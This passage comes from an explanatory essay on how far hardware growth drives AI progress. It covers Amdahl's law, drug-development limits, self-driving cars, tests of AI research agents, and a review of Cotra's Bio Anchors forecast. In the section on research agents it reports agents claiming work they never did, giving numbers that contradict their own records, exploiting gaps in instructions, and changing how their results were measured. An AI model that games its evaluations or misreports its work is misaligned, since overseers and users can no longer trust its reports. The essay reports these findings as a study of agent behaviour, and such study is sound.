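| Pull requests (changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People still have to review the code and decide what goes into a release, so most of the gain doesn't carry through to releases. By Amdahl's formula, the first and last rows are consistent if writing code was about a quarter of the work. Even infinitely fast writing would then have raised releases only 1.32-fold. This calculation is rough because some lines of code take more work than others.

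Demirer and colleagues also estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage. They get 0.25, on a scale where zero means that it can't replace any. Tadepalli's model of AI research used 0.61 on the same scale. If AI can do half the tasks, using 0.25 instead would lower the model's limit on the gain from unlimited computing from 2.96-fold to 1.26-fold.

The study was observational. It compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier, but people who adopt new tools early may differ in ways that their past activity doesn't reveal. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, figures from four app marketplaces are consistent with its findings. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't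 found them yet, and the data don't show which.

An optimist can answer that *p* changes. Autocomplete helped only with writing, while newer agents also prepare whole pull requests, which includes some work from later in the chain. Factory owners likewise gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories. Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size, but John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with a faster machine usually attempt a bigger job. A weather service, for example, uses a new supercomputer to run a more detailed forecast in the same amount of time.

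Amdahl's law therefore limits the gains for as long as people divide the work as they do now. AI may take over the reviewing too, but that depends on whether its reviews are good enough to trust, which nobody can work out from chip speed.

### When each addition doubles the work

For some problems, the amount of work grows so quickly with the problem's size that a faster computer hardly helps. Suppose a company has 46 possible projects and wants the most profitable combination it can afford. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, combinations. A computer that checks a billion a second needs about 20 hours to check them all. Each additional project doubles the number of combinations. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more projects in the same time.

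| How the work grows with the number of items, *n* | Items on the old computer | Items on one 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 46 | 46,000 |
| In proportion to *n*² | 46 | about 1,450 |
| In proportion to *n*³ | 46 | 460 |
| In proportion to 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 |

If hardware doubles every two years, the company can add one project every two years, which is the same fixed-step relationship with a very small step.

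Board games have the same problem. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, and a Go player about 250. A program that examined every possibility could look about two turns further ahead in chess on a machine 1,000 times as fast, but little more than one turn further in Go.

Go programs avoided a full search by examining fewer possibilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win from a given position. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Training AlphaGo took a lot of computing, but far less than a full search would have.

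Sometimes people can find the best answer without checking every possibility. A salesman who has to visit 60 cities and return home has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. In 2006, David Applegate and his colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Their program ruled out enormous numbers of routes at once. So the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice.

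The sceptic's argument is strongest for secret codes, because cryptographers choose codes for which nobody knows a shortcut. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours by trying one key after another. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits, so finding one in the same time would take 72 doublings in speed, or 144 years at one doubling every two years.

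Like Go, most practical problems need only a nearly perfect answer. But nobody knows in advance where a learned shortcut will fail. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another program had discovered. A hospital can't tolerate an occasional bad dose the way a delivery company can tolerate an occasional bad route.

### When the data are missing

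DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold had data that most fields lack. Since 1971 scientists have put the structures they measure into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the second version of AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 of them. By a common estimate, each structure costs $100,000 to measure, which puts the total at $17 billion. Training took a few weeks on 128 of Google's AI processor cores, a modest amount of computing even in 2020. Researchers also had a fair test of their programs every two years in the CASP contest.

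Using a regression, Thompson and colleagues attributed most of the progress in protein folding to computing. But in 1980 the archive held fewer than 100 protein structures, so a program like AlphaFold would have had almost nothing to learn from, however fast the computer.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline occurred even though computing had become vastly cheaper over the same period and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times as fast since the 1970s.

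Scannell and his colleagues blamed the decline in productivity on several things besides a lack of knowledge, including stricter regulators and competition from effective older drugs that had become cheap. Huge gains in hardware, including the field's own instruments, did not make new drugs cheaper, though costs might have risen even faster without computers. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In a 2020 follow-up, Scannell and others partly credited better information about the causes of disease, which fits the view that knowledge had been the scarcer input.

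Part of the difficulty is that only patients can show whether a drug is safe. Suppose it harms one person in 1,000. The chance that a trial with 3,000 patients includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A faster computer can generate candidate molecules more quickly, but it does not reduce the 3,000. And if the drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over five years, testing whether it does takes five years.

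Language models face a milder version of this problem. By the Chinchilla formula, unlimited computing with the same training text would lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.85. That is hardly better than the 1.86 that a developer gets from ten times the computing and about three times as much text. (The formula assumes that the model reads each text once. Reading it several times helps somewhat.)

Much practical knowledge isn't in any text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,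 which already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.74-fold to 2.62-fold.

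Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to watch someone do the work. But missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, because the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture that might have helped a model spot a problem.

The trial also had too little data. Forecasters had expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests don't automatically carry over to a laboratory, but weak evidence about how much AI helps today.

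Programs can sometimes generate the data they lack. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, which worked because the rules of Go fit into a short program that always identifies the winner. Nobody can write such a program for the human body, and a simulator good enough to replace drug trials would need much of the knowledge that trials now provide. Robots that run experiments day and night are more realistic for tasks such as growing cells, but the number of robots and the time cells take to grow would still limit how fast results arrive. Hanson's question to Moravec about fields limited by knowledge therefore remains a good one wherever data come from slow or expensive measurements.

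### When nobody has settled what the system should do

In 1986 the software engineer Fred Brooks (not the roboticist who answered Sutton) published "No Silver Bullet", an essay on why programming improves more slowly than hardware. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools, and essential ones, which come from the problem. Better tools can remove accidental difficulties, such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language. But if a tax program has to handle 30 kinds of income, somebody must work out the rules for all 30, however good the tools are.

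Brooks argued that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. His reasoning resembles Amdahl's law. Removing every accidental difficulty brings a tenfold gain only if they take up at least nine tenths of the work, and Brooks thought that earlier inventions had already removed most of them. Demirer and colleagues' results for AI coding tools fit his view so far.

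Self-driving cars are a harder test, because the companies had plenty of money and hardware. On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" (reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, 2016). Each car had eight cameras, a radar and a computer with more than 40 times the power of the previous one. The Drive reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", which means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Tesla planned to send the software to the cars later.

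Ten years later, Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), Tesla may let some of them stop supervising in the second quarter of 2027, but only in areas where its own robotaxis operate. Tesla has also told owners that the HW3 computer, which came out in 2019 and is faster than the 2016 computer, cannot support unsupervised driving.

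The cars did need better hardware, which supports the optimists' view. But Tesla could not have known in 2016 how much computing power would be enough, because that depended on the program, and nobody had yet written one that could do the job.

Tesla's robotaxis have recently made faster progress. They had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July 2026, over a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and nearly two million by the end of September. In November, Tesla opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*). But the robotaxis cover only parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoid highways, and they still carry a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

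Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, is further ahead. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By September 2026 the public could use it in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That month it gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, according to official figures in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

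On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars drove into a construction zone the week before, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them. Waymo said its cars' encounters with construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in every city.

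If the cars failed to detect the construction zone, better sensors or faster computers might help. If they detected it and drove in anyway, the problem is working out what the cones and signs mean. The traffic break is a clearer example of this second problem, since a human driver understands that nobody is supposed to use the lane beside a police car even when it is empty.

People also have to decide how safe a driverless car should be, and how a company can prove it. US roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation as for the drug trial, a company's cars would need to drive 250 to 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. Tesla's two million miles are less than 1% of that. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so companies can use them as earlier evidence, but then someone has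 to decide how far those results apply to deaths.

Machine learning weakens Brooks's argument, because a network can learn from millions of examples how people drive near roadworks, without anyone writing down every rule. Waymo's tenfold growth in about two years also shows that companies can make progress on essential difficulties. But Waymo and Tesla both narrowed the task first, by choosing areas and roads their cars could handle. Driving anywhere a person can, which Musk said the 2016 hardware could do, remains unsolved.

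### Could AI supply the missing pieces itself?

People have overcome these obstacles in the past by inventing a better method, collecting the data or working out the requirements. If general AI systems could do that work, more computing power would provide more of them, and hardware might be nearly sufficient after all. This is the best answer to the sceptics because it applies to all the obstacles. It also extends the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods keep replacing knowledge people built in by hand.

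In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on AI research. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, so that an agent could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

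The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

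More computing would probably not have fixed these papers. Both runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent. The extra computing used for step-by-step reasoning had made the writing and literature reviews much better than in earlier trials without it, but the main failures remained. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the run used the whole $3,000 budget in a little over two days and also failed to produce an original contribution.

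Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The graders' criticisms were specific, though, so bias probably doesn't explain such low scores.

More importantly, AI might advance without this kind of research. Agents are better at tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a training program faster. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long tasks in AI research and development and concluded that the agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Optimisers could still speed up AI a great deal. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and it is unclear whether an optimiser would have found the transformer.

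Agents also did badly in a larger, newer test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers in total, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

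OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on integrity in 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other agents. Astra also graded the papers, so its lead needs an independent check. If the lead is real, newer models may soon stop making false claims of this kind, though Astra's papers still fell short of what the scientists wanted.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) also reports signs of improvement. Across 70 research projects by coding agents, newer models tended to get higher scores from AI reviewers. As agents take over the programming, people spend more of their effort on specifying the task and how to judge the results. The agents sometimes exploited gaps in those instructions, and in some runs they changed how their own results would be measured. Someone still has to work out exactly what the system should do, which is the difficulty Brooks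 described.

These tests cover only a few models, and later models may pass them. If they do, hardware would matter more, because a company could use extra chips to do more research on methods, data and requirements. Fields that depend on slow measurements, such as drug development, would benefit least.

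## How has a detailed AI forecast built on computing trends held up?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a program that does as much computing as a brain, whereas Moravec had asked when a $1,000 computer would match the brain. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People usually call the report Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

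Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, and how much the requirement would fall as software improved. Her forecast is the date when a developer can first afford the required compute.

### How much computing would it take?

Nobody knew, so Cotra made six estimates from biology and gave each a probability. Four of them start from the brain's speed, and three of those assume a model that resembles existing neural networks. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the report, Rohin Shah works through the middle values for such a model:

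1. The brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶, guessing that the software of 2020 would need more computing than a brain to do the same work.
2. Neural networks have roughly one parameter for every 30 operations a second, so a model of this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
3. Larger models need more training examples. Extending the trend for language models gives about 10¹³ examples.
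4. Each example covers some length of experience, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. It is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while a research project can take years.
5. Multiplying speed by the number of examples gives 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon.

Cotra's own figure is ten times higher, at 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of the horizon, probably because she combined whole ranges of values instead of just the middle values. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the total is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 100 billion times as much as GPT-3 used.

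The table gives the middle value of each estimate, partly from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like model, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Model with a brain's speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
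| Brain-like model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Computing done by all animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The evolution estimate depends mostly on the computation done by simple worms called nematodes. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had a nematode's nervous system, which does about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, they would have done 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

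At the other extreme, a brain does only about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. Cotra multiplied this figure by a thousand or more, partly because AI models need far more examples than a person does. She still thought the resulting estimate was unlikely to be right, because companies could already have afforded a training run of nearly that size and would have been eager to profit from it.

Cotra gave a 90% chance that some amount of computing, up to roughly what evolution used, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. But she made this conditional on developers also having the right data and training environments, so her estimate doesn't imply that hardware alone would be enough.

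### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. She thought the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's national income. She also expected better software to halve the computing needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

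The two parts together gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052. Cotra listed reasons why it might arrive later, such as unreliable models or new regulation, or earlier, such as a more efficient method. She guessed that these roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

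In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had become more hopeful that training on short tasks would be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

In 2023 Tom Davidson revised the model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research on chips and software, which speeds up the development of the next generation. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Like Cotra, he assumed that developers would succeed by improving and scaling up existing methods rather than by discovering a new approach.

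### What critics said at the time

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's conclusion rested entirely on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any computation, even a simulation of evolution.

He was right about the later part of the forecast. In the model, computing can become up to about two million times cheaper by 2100, while spending can rise at most a few thousandfold, from $1 billion to 1% of a national income that has itself grown. In the first two decades, however, spending and software together contribute more than twice as much as cheaper hardware on a logarithmic scale, so an early date depended less on Moore's law than he suggested.

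He also noted, in a passing remark that turned out to matter more, that Cotra had based her forecast of software progress mainly on one paper, Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition networks. She had admitted, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this way of forecasting altogether. He argued that the computing needed depends on the technique used, and nobody knew which technique would work, so a calculation based on brains or worms would have no connection to the real date. Nobody could have built an aeroplane with reasonable effort in 1900, but by 1920 many people could, because they knew how. He also argued that if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date would be earlier than Cotra's either way.

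In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts human-level AI 30 years away.

This is partly a disagreement about rough estimates in general. Multiplying guesses can work surprisingly well. If five guesses are each too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of only about five. But this method assumes that every guess is roughly right. If the computing done by ancient worms is unrelated to how much an AI needs, including it in an average doesn't improve the average.

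Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that most of the critique attacked Cotra for assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that she had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method was useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive rather than finding the exact date. He reasoned that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive.

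On this reading, the report would be consistent with transformative AI arriving in 2030, even though Cotra gave that outcome less than a one in ten chance. People who had planned around the median of 2050 would have been badly unprepared for it.

### Scoring the inputs

We can't yet check the forecast's date for transformative AI, but we can check the inputs that predict the years since 2020. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's version with Epoch AI's data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander used that comparison to judge Cotra's report.

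According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They had expected software to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, or threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about three quarters of the error. Part of the rest is that neither model allowed for training runs becoming longer. (Confusingly, 3.6-fold is also Crox's figure for the *actual* growth in training compute, before counting software.)

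Cotra's forecast of training compute was very close for 2025. She estimated that training DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If prices halved every 2.5 years, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. But Cotra also expected growth in training compute to slow to less than twofold a year after 2025, while Epoch AI expects the faster trend to continue through 2030.

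Cotra's software estimate went wrong because she adjusted an earlier finding. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a task that no AI can do. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years.

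This argument was reasonable, but its conclusion was backwards. Alexander explains that measured software progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet at recognising images was easy, and researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. Leading models were working on harder tasks, where more improvements remained.

When the gap to close is large, a small error in the growth rate changes the forecast a lot. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target as twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years.

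| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's rates after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Expected growth, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.7-fold | Crox's growth in computing, with software improving 1.57-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | Crox's growth in computing, with software improving threefold | 12 | 2032 |
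| 36-fold | Crox's growth in computing, with software improving tenfold | 8 | 2028 |

These dates come from a simpler calculation than the real models, which include limits on spending and software. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, including its feedback loop, and got a date of 2030.

The third and fifth rows use other estimates of software progress, by Patel and Han and by Epoch AI. Researchers still disagree about how fast software improves, so the threefold rate that Alexander treats as true is also an estimate. If Patel and Han's small models are a good guide, Cotra's error was much smaller than Alexander says, though still in the same direction.

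Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed the underlying weakness in 2022. He guessed that software would improve faster than Cotra expected, and pointed out that she had used single values instead of ranges for the rates of progress in prices and software. Her biological estimates of the computing needed covered a huge range, but a tenfold error in that figure moves the date by less than two years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. A range of growth rates like the one in the table would have made an early date look much more likely.

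Alexander argues that Cotra's framework was sound, and that correcting two numbers, the growth rates of computing and of software efficiency, would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. Correcting the software rate alone would have been nearly enough. Removing every biological estimate except the most plausible one hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out.

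But he uses "prescient" to mean that the corrected date matches what forecasters believe in 2026. Forecasters can all be wrong together, particularly when many use the same computing data or learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. The scoring so far shows that she predicted computing well and software badly, but it doesn't show that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or any other amount in her table, would produce transformative AI.

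### Did reasoning models change the method?

Alexander also thinks that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has not happened. He says AI has kept improving smoothly with effective compute, apart from a change around 2024, when developers began to use much more test-time compute. He doesn't consider that change large enough to count.

One critic of his review replied that Yudkowsky had meant exactly this kind of change. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before it, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning at length before answering, and Cotra's model tracked only training compute.

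A defender of Cotra replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that developers could not keep making gains this way because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person to do the task. The defender argued that training compute would matter more in the long run because it had grown by many powers of ten and could still grow by several more.

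The critic has the better evidence so far. On the index kept by Epoch AI, reasoning models have added about 8 points a year to the pace of progress. If ten times the training compute adds about 9 points, as it did for Llama models, those 8 points are equivalent to multiplying training compute by nearly eight every year. A forecast should include a gain that large. The gain has also lasted two years, though that is too short to show it will continue.

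Reasoning models still fit Cotra's framework if we count them as software progress. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate roughly does this, since it includes post-training. But nobody could have worked out that rate in 2020 by extending the trend for image-recognition networks. Yudkowsky was right that new methods would bring the date closer in a way the model couldn't predict. His further claim that such calculations have no connection to reality looks too strong, because Cotra's predictions about computing were accurate and progress has stayed fairly smooth.

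### How far along is AI now?

If software efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the median of Cotra's lifetime estimate, 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 did not have an effect like the Industrial Revolution, so the low probability she gave that estimate looks justified.

It is still about a hundredth of what the short-horizon estimate requires. Alexander considers that estimate ruled out because, when he wrote, AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. But he is comparing METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a finished model can complete, with Cotra's horizon, which measures how much experience a model needs for each training example. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that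 take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training is more effective than Cotra assumed in 2020.

If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training run will reach the short-horizon estimate around mid-2027 and the medium-horizon estimate, which Cotra thought most likely, around the end of 2030. Reaching those levels would provide the first real test of the biological estimates themselves. The later date is less certain because training runs cannot keep getting longer and chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute.

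Alexander says that current forecasts of human-level AI mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but some are later. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts who assume that such AI arrives this century. The medians differ partly because of definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.
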